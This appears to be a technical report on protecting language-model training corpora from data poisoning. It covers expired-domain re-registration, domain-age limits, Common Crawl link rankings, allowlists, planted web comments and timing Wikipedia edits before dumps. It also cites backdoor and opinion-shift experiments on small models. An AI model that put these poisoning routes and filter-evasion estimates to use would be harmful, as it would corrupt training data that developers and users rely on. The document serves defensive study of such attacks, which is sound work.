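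The better filter is weakest against the case in the third row. Registrars may sell a customer's domain during the first 45 days after it expires, while they still control it. When Lauinger and colleagues studied GoDaddy, the largest registrar, it began auctioning names on the 26th day. A name sold this way keeps its registration, its registrar and its original creation date. The researchers warn that such sales defeat any check that depends on a new registration. The remaining clues are changes in the name servers and in what the site publishes.

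Buying an expired domain to get past an age check can cost more than registering a new one. Buyers at expired-domain auctions compete for names with age and visitors. In 2017, services that race to register a deleted name the moment it becomes available charged up to ten times the normal yearly fee. An expired domain that nobody else wants costs no more than a new one, but it tends to have fewer old links.

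A developer can also use the creation date to keep the choir's concert reports. Pages that the crawler stored before 20 May 2025 come from the earlier registration, so the developer can keep those and reject later captures.

### Finding re-registered domains at scale

*Echoes of the Past*, a February 2026 paper by Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, presents EchoLoc, a system that automatically detects re-registered domains. The system takes in a frequently updated feed of WHOIS records. When a domain appears as newly registered, EchoLoc searches older records for the same name and counts a re-registration if it finds one with an earlier creation date. This works for any top-level domain whose records include creation dates, and it doesn't require processing enormous zone files every day.

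In 32 days from July to August 2025, the team found 1.5 million re-registrations, about 46,600 a day. The paper gives this as 1.04% of 144.6 million registrations, but that total probably includes existing registrations whose records the software processed. Otherwise there would have been about 4.5 million new registrations a day, some 25 times the rate at which new generic domains appeared in the count by Sommese and colleagues. The percentage therefore probably makes re-registration look rarer than it is. Infoblox's 2026 figures give a better idea of the proportion. About 50,400 dropped generic domains were re-registered each day, nearly one in five new registrations, and under .com the share was 24.5%. Both counts leave out names sold before deletion.

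EchoLoc's second stage classifies websites by what the new owners publish. The team kept only domains that Infoblox's customers had looked up since the re-registration, about 66,000. The researchers trained a classifier on 2,000 re-registered domains that a security professional had sorted by hand. The classifier uses page structure, a screenshot and a language model's assessment. On test data, it sorted websites into malicious and benign with 98.1% accuracy. It caught 95% of the malicious sites, and 95% of the sites it called malicious really were. The paper doesn't report how many re-registrations the first stage misses.

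The classifier is unlikely to be as accurate on poisoned pages. Of the 3,841 malicious sites that were new to Infoblox's threat data, 3,039 were gambling sites, and most of the rest offered adult content or scams. One domain, which had belonged to a local golf club since 1998, now offers a slot-machine app. A classifier trained on such sites learns to detect that kind of content, and would probably label the golf club's old domain benign if it hosted plausible answers to programming questions. The team also drops domains that are still empty a week after the first visit, but Infoblox reports that buyers may leave a domain parked for weeks.

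The team combined the classifier's verdicts with Infoblox's existing threat data and counted 86.1% of the re-registered domains in customer traffic as benign. Rejecting all of these domains would therefore exclude about six harmless ones for each malicious one. Some of the harmless domains would be useless in a corpus anyway, because newly re-registered domains often show error screens or half-finished pages. Others belong to people who bought a good name and built a legitimate site on it.

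A more moderate rule would treat a re-registered domain as new instead of blocking it. Its age would count from the latest creation date, and its old links and past record would stop counting in its favour. An honest buyer would then wait as long as anyone else with a new site. An organisation that forgets to renew its domain and later registers it again would also lose its standing, though Muzammil and colleagues think this is uncommon because owners get several chances to recover a name before deletion. Hidden registrant details make it impossible to tell returning owners from new ones in bulk.

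More than half of the re-registered domains in the study first existed in 2023 or later, so many had little reputation to inherit. A developer could first look up the minority with old links, since those need attention.

### Predicting abuse on the first day

Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016), in *PREDATOR*, tried to recognise bad domains before anything appeared on them, using only information available at registration. They reasoned that spammers need many domains and therefore register them in bursts, often with similar names. On five months of .com and .net registrations, the system detected 70% of the abusive domains and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the others.

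Sommese and colleagues counted about 9.1 million new .com and .net domains in three months. At that scale, a 0.35% error rate would wrongly flag up to 32,000 harmless domains. But an age limit would hold back all 9.1 million, so prediction would affect far fewer harmless sites if it worked against poisoning.

There is little reason to think that systems for detecting malicious domains at registration would catch a poisoner. The DNS Abuse Institute (2023) describes two of them, PREDATOR and PREMADOMA (used for .eu), as aimed mainly at bulk registrations, and a poisoner might need only a few domains. If a crawler stored 100 pages from each domain and a third of them survived filtering, eight domains would supply 250 documents. The registries for .nl and .uk run their own systems.

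Outsiders can't easily copy systems that predict domain abuse at registration. *Using Machine Learning to Identify Domain Abuse at Time of Registration* (Robberechts, 2022) lists the assumptions behind these predictions, including that abusers reuse registration details and give false contact information. Testing these assumptions requires the registrant's name, address, email and telephone number, which privacy rules hide from everyone except the registry and registrar. A corpus developer would need a registry's cooperation or would have to rely on registration dates and domain names.

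When a group of sites was registered on the same day, as the five Pravda sites for Western readers were, investigators who have found one can sometimes use the dates and names in registration data to find the others. They can't find subdomains this way.

### Google's rule on expired domains

Google Search has dealt with a commercial version of this problem for years, since people buy expired domains to get their pages ranked higher. In March 2024 it added a rule against the practice. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines expired domain abuse as buying an expired name and using it mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little or no value to users. Its example is a former medical site that a new owner fills with low-quality casino pages. Google's current spam policies keep the definition and add other examples, such as casino content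 on a former elementary school's site.

Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and owners can request another review after a manual penalty. Google does not publish how its systems detect a change in domain ownership.

Google judges a reused domain by the new site's purpose and quality, so a change of owner alone breaks no rule. Buyers may use an old name for a new, original site that serves people first. This does little harm to honest buyers, but it also limits what a corpus developer can borrow from the policy, because a poisoned document that reads like a useful forum answer doesn't fit a definition of abuse based on worthless content. The developer can still use the idea that a previous owner's reputation should not help the next one.

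There is little evidence of the rule's effect. According to Search Engine Land's *Google March 2024 core update rollout is now complete* (2024), Google said that users would see 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content. That is Google's own estimate for the whole update, which also changed the core ranking systems and added rules against mass-produced pages. No separate figure for expired domains appears to exist. People still trade these domains, as the counts from 2025 and 2026 show, but they also buy them for resale, for leftover visitors and for ordinary websites.

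### How many honest sites are young

An age limit affects every new domain, so its cost depends mainly on how many there are. Sommese and colleagues counted 16.3 million new generic domains in 92 days, or about 177,000 a day. Infoblox's figures for 2026 imply roughly 250,000 a day. Multiplying by the length of the wait gives the number of domains below the limit at any moment:

| Minimum age | Domains below it, 2023–24 rate | Domains below it, 2026 rate |
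|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 million | 8 million |
| 90 days | 16 million | 23 million |
| 180 days | 32 million | 45 million |
| 1 year | 65 million | 92 million |

These figures are somewhat too high for the longer periods because registrars remove some domains early. The figures also exclude country-code domains. Lauinger and colleagues found that more than 20% of .com domains disappear each year, which provides a cross-check. If .com is not shrinking, new names must replace them, so about a fifth of .com domains are less than a year old at any time.

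Estimates of how many new domains are honest vary widely. Sommese and colleagues cite Akamai, which classed 20.1% of the new domains it saw as malicious, and Palo Alto Networks, which classed 70% as malicious, suspicious or not safe for work. Taken at face value, these figures leave 30% to 80% outside those categories, or 5 to 13 million domains with a 90-day limit and the lower rate of new domains. Both companies sell protection against such domains, and their categories differ too much for a more precise figure.

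An age limit would remove a much smaller share of the text than of the domains, because many new domains have no real website and Common Crawl's crawler prioritizes hosts with many links. Nobody appears to have measured what share of a corpus comes from domains under a given age. It would be sensible for a developer to estimate this share before choosing a limit, by looking up the domain registrations for a few thousand surviving pages.

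A minimum domain age would affect news more than reference material, since an encyclopedia article about rivers is just as useful six months later. If a group of local reporters starts a news site in May, a 180-day limit would exclude everything crawled before November, including their reports on a summer flood or an election. Later crawls might pick up some of those articles, but a crawler with limited capacity does not return to every page. The limit would also affect a long-established newspaper that moves to a new domain, because its domain age would reset to zero.

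Minimum-age rules affect temporary sites the most. Infoblox lists conferences and other events, charity drives, political campaigns and crisis responses among the sources of dropped domains. People often pay for such names for only one year, so many of these sites would never meet a one-year minimum. Waiting and refetching a page can also replace good text with bad. Muzammil and colleagues found that the official site of a scientific conference, created in 2023, had since become a gambling site. A developer who rejected the 2023 copy and returned two years later would have collected the gambling content instead.

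### Holding pages back

The developer can avoid that mistake by storing a copy of the page when the crawler first finds it and holding that copy in quarantine. Before releasing it, the developer checks that the domain still exists, that its creation date has not changed and that no blocklist has added it in the meantime. An honest conference site that expires on schedule would fail the first check, so a missing domain should count against a page only if it disappeared well before the end of the registration period the owner had paid for.

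Quarantine adds less delay than its length suggests, because training corpora are already old when models are released. Dolma 3's crawls end in December 2024, and its developers released their model in 2025. A 90-day quarantine on a collection that goes back to 2013 would affect only pages from the last few crawls, and much of the waiting would have happened anyway. Quarantine is a bigger drawback for a developer who wants a model to know about the previous month's events.

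The benefit of delaying trust in a new domain depends on whether anyone notices the site during the delay. A study that Sommese and colleagues cite found that the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. Even a few days' delay defeats an attack that has to finish within a day. Someone who wants text in a training corpus has no such deadline, since crawls and training runs are months apart.

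Waiting adds almost nothing to the attacker's costs. Registrants pay by the year, so an age limit of up to one year leaves the fee unchanged, while a limit between one and two years doubles it because the attacker has to renew once. According to the formula for the number of domains needed, excluding half of the attacker's domains would also double the cost, but the age limit would hold back about a fifth of all .com domains. An age limit still stops people who act on impulse or need quick results, and it gives defenders more time to discover a campaign.

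A minimum domain age of 180 days would have let in pages from the first Pravda sites for Western readers on 21 December 2023, seven weeks before VIGINUM exposed the sites. A one-year minimum would have kept them out until June 2024, by which time a developer could have had them on a blocklist for four months.

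## Link-based rankings and allowlists

Links are evidence that other people find a domain's pages worth reading, whereas its registration date shows only how long somebody has held it. When a university library links to a site, someone there has usually looked at it first, and a stranger can't easily add the link. Search engines have used links to rank pages since the 1990s, and Common Crawl uses them to decide what to fetch. An allowlist relies on human judgement more directly, because people choose the sources.

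### PageRank and harmonic centrality

PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, define the score r of a page p as

r(p) = α × Σ r(q) / ω(q) + (1 − α) / N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of pages q links to, and N is the total number of pages. With α at its usual value of 0.85, each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page gets an equal share of the remaining 15%. Software repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

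Harmonic centrality ignores how important the linking sites are and counts clicks instead:

H(v) = Σ 1 / d(u, v)

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of clicks needed to get from site u to site v. A site one click away from v adds 1, a site two clicks away adds a half, and a site with no path to v adds nothing.

Suppose the web had four sites. A newspaper links to a library and a chess club, the library links to the newspaper, and the chess club links to the library. The fourth site, on a fresh domain, links to the newspaper but has no incoming links. The chess club's harmonic centrality is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, because it can be reached in one click from the newspaper and in two clicks from each of the other sites. The last two columns show the scores after the chess club adds a link to the fresh domain.

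| Site | PageRank | Harmonic centrality | PageRank after the new link | Harmonic centrality after the new link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.387 | 2.5 | 0.387 | 2.5 |
| Library | 0.374 | 2.5 | 0.288 | 2.5 |
| Chess club | 0.202 | 2.0 | 0.202 | 2.0 |
| Fresh domain | 0.038 | 0 | 0.123 | 1.83 |

One link from the chess club's modest site raises the new domain's harmonic centrality from zero to almost the club's score, because anyone who can reach the club can now reach the new domain with one more click. Its PageRank rises less, to about three fifths of the club's. The last two columns would be the same if the fourth site were an expired domain whose new owner had inherited the club's old link.

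Common Crawl's ranks evidently depend on incoming links, although its *cc webgraph statistics* writes the distance as running from the site to the others. That definition would raise a site's rank for its outgoing links, which anyone can add freely. Common Crawl's own spam checks look for low-ranking domains with too many outgoing links, and such domains would be unlikely to rank low if those links raised their rank.

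### How Common Crawl uses the ranks

According to slides by Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel (2023), titled *Common Crawl*, the crawler used PageRank until 2012 and then relied for some years on web addresses and rankings donated by the search engine blekko. It has used harmonic centrality since 2017 because that measure holds up better against link spam.

Common Crawl's software collects links from three monthly crawls, merges all the hosts under each registered domain and ranks the domains. These ranks guide the next three crawls, so a new link can take months to have any effect. Common Crawl (2026) reports that the graph built from the crawls of May to July 2026 contains 118.0 million domains and 2.8 billion links. The graph includes links to images, scripts and fonts as well as links that readers click. A domain can therefore rank well because other sites load a file from it, even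 if no one recommends its pages. Someone who re-registers a lapsed domain would presumably inherit its rank if working sites still load scripts from it.

A domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler may sample. It also influences whether the crawler reads the domain's sitemap, a file listing the site's pages, and affects each page's score. Nagel explained the scoring to a researcher, Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The software adds a little to a page's score for each day since the last fetch, and more if the crawler has never seen the page. It subtracts a little for each day since it last found a link to the page, and a set amount for errors. It then drops pages below a threshold, along with the lowest-scoring pages of any domain that has reached its limit. The database also deletes addresses that the crawler hasn't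 come across for 13 months.

In June 2026 the resulting crawl captured 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). That is fewer than three in ten of the domains in the graph. However, 479 million of the page addresses were new to the archive, so the ranking does not shut out new pages.

Nobody seems to have independently checked how well the ranks work. Behrendt (2022) asked in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* how much of the web the archive covers, and Nagel replied that he could not say whether his ranks were better or worse than other public site rankings. Those rankings publish only their top million sites, far too few to guide a crawl of this size.

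### What a domain with few links gets

The crawler finds addresses through links on pages it has already fetched and through sitemaps, which it reads mainly on high-ranking domains. A domain that nobody links to therefore has no obvious way in. A single link from any crawled page can be enough for the crawler to discover the domain, which then falls under the lowest limits. Nagel gives these for 2022, with a sliding scale between the two columns:

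| Limit | Top-ranked domains | Domains below rank 64 million, or not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

A limit of 1,000 addresses would not stop a small poisoning attempt. If one page in eighteen survived filtering, as in the simulation by Graf and colleagues, a domain that reached the limit would contribute about 55 documents, and five such domains more than 250. But the crawler may take far fewer pages than the limit allows. It took only about 85 per crawl from the endless Nepenthes maze, though that site is built to waste crawlers' time and so is a poor guide to ordinary ones.

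The limit on subdomains is more useful, since subdomains are free. For example, the crawler would have taken six of the Pravda network's 140 subdomains if the domain had stayed in the lowest group. It evidently did not stay there, because twelve monthly crawls at 1,000 addresses each could have collected at most 12,000 of the network's English-language articles, less than a third of the number the archive gained in a year. If the 2022 limits still applied, this supports DFRLab's guess that the domain's rating had risen.

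The advantages of a high rank are also limited. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive because its crawler obeys robots.txt files and avoids overloading servers.

### TrustRank

Neither measure takes into account whether a site is honest. TrustRank adds that information by starting from sites that a person has checked. It relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones, because their owners have little reason to. Gyöngyi and colleagues use the PageRank formula but divide the fixed 15% among only the checked sites instead of all sites. Trust passes along links, shrinking with each step, and each link passes on less when its page has more links.

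A small example in the paper shows two ways this can go wrong. It has seven pages, four good and three bad, and two of the good ones are checked seeds. One good page gets a trust score of zero because nobody links to it. A bad page gets 0.13, slightly more than one of the good pages, because a seed links to it by mistake. According to the paper, such links can come from unmoderated message boards, or spammers can attract them by setting up useful pages.

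The team tested the method on 31 million sites indexed by the AltaVista search engine by August 2003. To find seeds, they ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from them. The top of that ranking was full of spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory. The team therefore kept only sites listed in a major directory, which reduced 25,000 candidates to about 7,900. They examined the best 1,250 by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. Each accepted site had an identifiable institution or company responsible for its contents, which made it less likely to deteriorate soon.

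They then judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites, drawn equally from 20 groups that each held 5% of all PageRank. Of the 748 usable sites, 135 were spam. The five groups with the highest TrustRank contained almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. Spam sites in that PageRank group fell an average of seven groups under TrustRank.

TrustRank was much weaker further down the ranking. Accepting the top ten groups would have kept 55% of the good sites, but 14% of the accepted sites would have been spam, compared with 18% in the whole sample. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links and scored zero, so the method could not separate the honest ones from spam. One of the paper's authors made all the judgements because the team couldn't find an available search-engine expert.

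A high TrustRank would give a corpus developer a good reason to keep a page, but a low one would be a poor reason to remove it. *Topical TrustRank* criticises TrustRank because its seeds may not cover enough subjects, so good sites on neglected subjects would receive little trust. TrustRank would score a new domain at or near zero, but an expired domain would keep its trust as long as the old links stayed up.

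### The cost of a better rank

Common Crawl says that harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate than PageRank but does not estimate the cost of manipulating either. The size of the graph suggests why adding domains that link to one another achieves little. About 30 million domains form a core in which every domain can reach every other by following links. A domain four clicks from all of them scores 7.5 million from the core alone, whereas 10,000 domains registered to link directly to it would add only 10,000.

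Large numbers of linked sites can still get pages into the crawl. In October 2017, the year Common Crawl adopted harmonic centrality, its crawler found a cluster of linked spam sites and collected 56 million pages, 1.5% of that crawl, from 70,000 domains. The links pointed to 320,000 domains and 2.5 billion subdomains. Nagel responded by limiting subdomains and searching for domains with unusually many subdomains or outgoing links for their rank. Once this search finds part of a cluster, the rest can be found by following the links. The search would not detect a poisoner with a few small sites.

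Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, writes for the Common Crawl Foundation that one link from the web's core could raise a site's harmonic centrality more than dozens of links from isolated sites. Search marketers already use the published ranks to compare domains and choose where to seek links, hoping to appear more often in training data. So there is a market for better ranks, though nobody has published what a given improvement costs.

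Expired domains offer a shortcut. A rough, informal scan has turned up a few with decent positions in Common Crawl's ranks.

Rankings of popular sites are even easier to influence. The researchers who published the Tranco list in 2019 tested four widely used rankings and found that outsiders could change a domain's position in all of them. A single request could be enough to do this in the ranking by Alexa, a web traffic company. Tranco combines several rankings over thirty days, so brief manipulation has less effect. Filters such as URLhaus exempt popular domains, so a domain with a faked position could escape them.

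### What a minimum rank would remove

A developer could go further than the crawler and reject pages from domains below a certain rank. The easiest version rejects pages whose host is missing from the link graph. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, discarded about 5% of their documents for this reason, whereas Ostendorff found that fewer than 0.3% of hosts were missing. One figure counts documents and the other counts hosts, but dates probably explain much of the gap. Ostendorff matched the graph to the crawl. Badoni and colleagues applied a graph from 2023 and 2024 to pages crawled before 2023, and some of those sites may have gone offline in between. The rule discards little data if the dates match, but it would probably stop few attackers, because the crawler usually needs a link to find a site.

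A higher minimum would remove useful text. Badoni and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on documents chosen by their hosts' position in the graph and tested them on 23 tasks. Models trained on the documents that scored highest on a measure closely related to PageRank averaged 39.6%, against 39.8% for a random choice. On factual questions, documents from hosts with few connections, such as a dance company's site or a personal writing blog, led to a score of 35.4%, against 34.2% for a random choice and 33.9% for the best-connected hosts. An equal mix of documents from the least and best-connected hosts did best overall, with 41.4%. These differences are small and come from small models, but they give no reason to think that obscure sites are worthless.

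Ostendorff similarly simulated a crawl of a tenth of the pages. Depending on the classifier, a crawler that visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as one that visited them in random order. A crawler with perfect knowledge of each host's quality would have collected four to eight times as many. Ordering by centrality also roughly halved the number of top-level domains among the collected pages.

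He suggests that the crawler fetch three pages from each host, score their text and then crawl the best hosts in depth. On small budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. However, a new site with three fluent pages would qualify without any links, which would remove one of the few obstacles to poisoning through new domains.

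Mozilla Foundation (2024) objects that the current crawler favours domains with many links, which makes it less likely to include sites by digitally marginalised communities. A minimum rank would exclude more of these sites.

### Reddit votes as an allowlist

OpenAI built WebText, the training data for its 2019 language model GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (Reddit's net count of votes). It avoided crawling the web indiscriminately because much of the text in Common Crawl was unintelligible. This method produced 45 million links and, after cleaning and deduplication, just over 8 million documents. DCLM's unfiltered pool from Common Crawl contains about 200 billion documents, roughly 25,000 times as many.

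GPT-2 set new records on seven of the eight language-modelling tests OpenAI chose. OpenAI did not report results for an equally large model trained on an ordinary crawl, so it is unclear how much selecting the training pages contributed.

WebText selected pages by the votes their links received, regardless of publisher, so a page on a week-old domain could qualify with just three votes. A backdoor may need only a few hundred documents. OpenAI kept its copy private, so others who wanted a similar corpus had to collect the links and download the pages again. This exposed them to split-view poisoning, like users of the image lists.

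### Openly licensed corpora

Recent projects choose sources mainly for legal reasons. The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025, contains about 1 trillion tokens of English text that is in the public domain or under open licences. Part of it comes from Common Crawl pages with Creative Commons licences. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual collection chosen by similar criteria, with about 2 trillion tokens from government records, digitised books and newspapers, scientific papers, code and some web text.

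The table compares these collections with DCLM-baseline, which *DataComp-LM* produced by filtering an open crawl. Each project chose its own tests, so the last column allows only a rough comparison of the corpora. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Corpus | Selection rule | Size | Reported model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | linked on Reddit with at least three karma | 8 million documents | records on seven of eight language-modelling tests in 2019 |
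| Common Pile | public domain or open licence, English | 1 trillion tokens | two 7-billion-parameter models about level with Meta's Llama 1 and 2 of that size |
| Common Corpus | public domain or open licence, many languages | 2 trillion tokens | two small models comparable to others of their size |
| DCLM-baseline | classifier's choice from Common Crawl | 3.8 trillion tokens | 64% on MMLU with 7 billion parameters, against 66% for Llama 3 8B |

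The filtered crawl, DCLM-baseline, seems to produce better models than the Common Pile for the same amount of training. A model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline beat Llama 2 7B by five percentage points on MMLU, using a seventh of the computation. The Common Pile's models matched Llama 2 after training on a trillion tokens or more. This comparison is indirect, and the developers also used different training methods.

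An open licence doesn't make a source safe, since anyone can put a licence notice on a page. Openly licensed corpora may still resist poisoning, because much of their text comes from institutions whose collections outsiders can't easily change. An attacker can't add an article to a library's scans of nineteenth-century newspapers, for example. Code is more exposed, because anybody can publish a repository under an open licence. The source-code filters that Zhang and colleagues tested kept almost all of Poison Fountain's faulty code.

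### Arguments over allowlists

Supporters of allowlists value knowing where the text came from. Langlais and colleagues record the address and licence of most documents in Common Corpus. They argue that this lets anyone audit a model's training data and lets developers publish it legally without relying on copyright exceptions. The corpus also adds text that crawls lack. Among FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains, less than 1% of the domain names and 2% of the pages also appear in Common Corpus. A short list is also easier to defend, because a few people can read it and agree on what belongs there.

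Critics first object that corpora built from selected sources are too small. By Langlais and colleagues' own count, recent publicly documented models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, at least seven times the size of Common Corpus. Supporters of open crawls also doubt that selected sources produce better models. *DataComp-LM* reports that a model trained on RefinedWeb, which comes only from a filtered crawl, scored 36.9 on a core set of tasks, while models trained on two corpora that added selected sources such as Wikipedia scored 35.0 and 35.3. The paper notes that both of those corpora relied on a poorer method of extracting text, which could explain part of the gap.

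Language coverage is another problem. The Common Pile is entirely in English, and WebText reflects what Reddit's mostly English-speaking users chose to share. Common Corpus does better, with at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages, but many languages have few institutions that publish large open archives. Allowlists also exclude new writers by design, because a fixed list can't include a site until somebody reviews it, and few people would review a site as small as a local reporter's new one.

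A fixed list of approved domains keeps out poisoned pages on newly registered domains, but strangers can still add poisoned text to approved sites through comments and edits. An approved domain that expires also stays on the list at least until somebody checks its registration record again. Checking these records takes less than ten minutes for a thousand domains, while checking millions would take weeks.

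## Poison on established sites through comments and Wikipedia edits

An old registration, a high rank and a place on an allowlist are evidence about a site's owner, but many sites also publish text by visitors. A comment under a newspaper article or an edit to an encyclopedia entry appears on the same domain as the owner's text, so a domain check can't tell them apart.

### From a comment box to a corpus

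Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a finished corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 for signs of commenting software and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with questions and answers of about 38 words. They then extracted the text with the same program that Dolma 3's developers used, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Dolma 3's filters kept 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments remained after extraction.

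The product is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the published inputs support the lower figure, and Graf and colleagues do not explain the difference. At 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents, enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, would have to try about 190,000 pages:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 190,000 |
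| The page has comments | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| The planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | about 255 |

Most of the 190,000 pages have no comments, so an attacker would post closer to 6,500 comments. If these were spread over thousands of sites, each owner would see only one or two, too few to look like a campaign.

The filters in this test included URL blocklists, so the 5.5% pass rate already accounts for them. These had little to flag because the domains belong to honest owners. The other filters judge the page as a whole, and a short comment changes a long article very little. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time. The rate for planted comments was about a quarter lower, but Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. Having a language model repeatedly rewrite the comments to get past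 the filters did not significantly improve the pass rate. Whether a page passes apparently depends more on the rest of the page than on the comment's wording.

### What the estimate leaves out

To avoid harming anyone, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installations of commenting software and simulated the rest on stored pages. Their estimate therefore doesn't account for spam filtering and moderation, which would block some of the comments on live sites.

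A page can also display old comments without accepting new ones from strangers. In the paper's appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had forms that needed no account. This must be a different sample from the one used for the main estimate, which had half as many pages. If the 23% also held for the main sample, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%, and placing 250 documents would take about 820,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider up to a million attempts feasible with automated commenting.

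The estimate also doesn't account for whether the crawler returns to a page. The team sampled pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, but the crawler captures a planted comment only if it fetches the page again after the comment is posted. Its budget is limited, so it will skip some of these pages.

The paper compares the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of documents in the finished dataset. An attacker would also have to comment on every page that allows it to reach 0.13%.

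### Why advertisements failed

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements do not work as a way to put text on other people's pages. This had seemed possible because networks such as Google's fill advertising space automatically by auction, so an advertiser can appear on thousands of sites whose owners never see the advertisement beforehand.

Common Crawl stores a page as the server sends it, without running its scripts. The team examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl. 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders that a script would have filled later, and none contained a text advertisement.

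The researchers then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most slots filled, but 75.9% of them held a separate frame whose contents a text extractor can't read. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was Google's topic suggestions and stray code, with nothing from advertisers.

The test did not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that site owners place themselves. These can contain ordinary text, but they are hard to spread over many sites because each owner chooses them. The result for automatic advertisements presumably also applies to comments that a site loads with a script, so Common Crawl's copy of the page should not include them.

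### What planted comments did to small models

To see whether such comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in invented questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

For each pair of competitors, the team held back 20 questions with answers. It measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the favourable answer than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model without a preference would score about 50%, and the clean models scored between 52% and 55%. The team then gave each model instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations, using data that contained no poison. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added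 to the score of a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

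Before tuning, the poison clearly shifted every model. At the lowest rate, the effect was larger in larger models, even though the proportion of poison was the same. The largest model trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest, and therefore on twenty times as many planted answers, which fits the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the two largest models. The remaining effect was two or three points at most, which may be noise with only 20 test questions per pair. The planted text in these runs looked like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily spot. Plain questions and answers without labels, the form closest to a real comment, shifted the raw models about as much but had no effect on the two largest models after tuning. These models are very small by current standards, and the team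 measured which answer a model assigned a higher probability, not what it would tell a user.

The doses were also larger than the percentages suggest. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even a 0.001% dose is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the experiment. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to try about eight million pages to get that many into a corpus. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 comments could shift a model's opinion.

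Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase them:

- Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents.
- Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2%.
- Answers that repeated the question word for word after a trigger survived in 1.0%.
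- Harmful answers to a question with a trigger kept their content in 70.0%, but the trigger itself survived in only 6.7%.

Rewriting would therefore probably stop the gibberish backdoor for which 250 documents were enough, but it would let most slanted opinions through.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia has far better moderation than a typical comment section, but a dump of the site keeps any bad edit that editors haven't undone when the article is copied. Carlini and colleagues studied how often an attacker could exploit this by editing an article shortly before it is copied, which they call frontrunning.

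At the time of the study, dumps of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software went through the articles in the same order and at a similar speed each time, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour.

To measure how long bad edits last, the researchers searched all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for comments indicating that an editor was undoing something, and assumed that the edit before each of these was the bad one. About half of the bad edits lasted less than five minutes, but roughly 32% lasted more than an hour, and the average was 2.5 hours.

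Combining the two measurements, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a dump. They counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest moment at which the software could have copied the article and would still have stood at the latest such moment. The estimate depends on several other assumptions:

- Wikipedia does not slow down or block the attacker. The paper says that both would probably keep the real share lower.
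- The attacker picks the best possible timing, which the researchers could work out only afterwards.
- The attacker tries each article once. Repeated attempts on a few articles would succeed more often.

The researchers did not edit Wikipedia, so no experiment confirms the figure. Their data also include only bad edits that someone noticed and reverted. A plausible false sentence that no one questions stays in every later dump, so an attacker does not need to time the edit.

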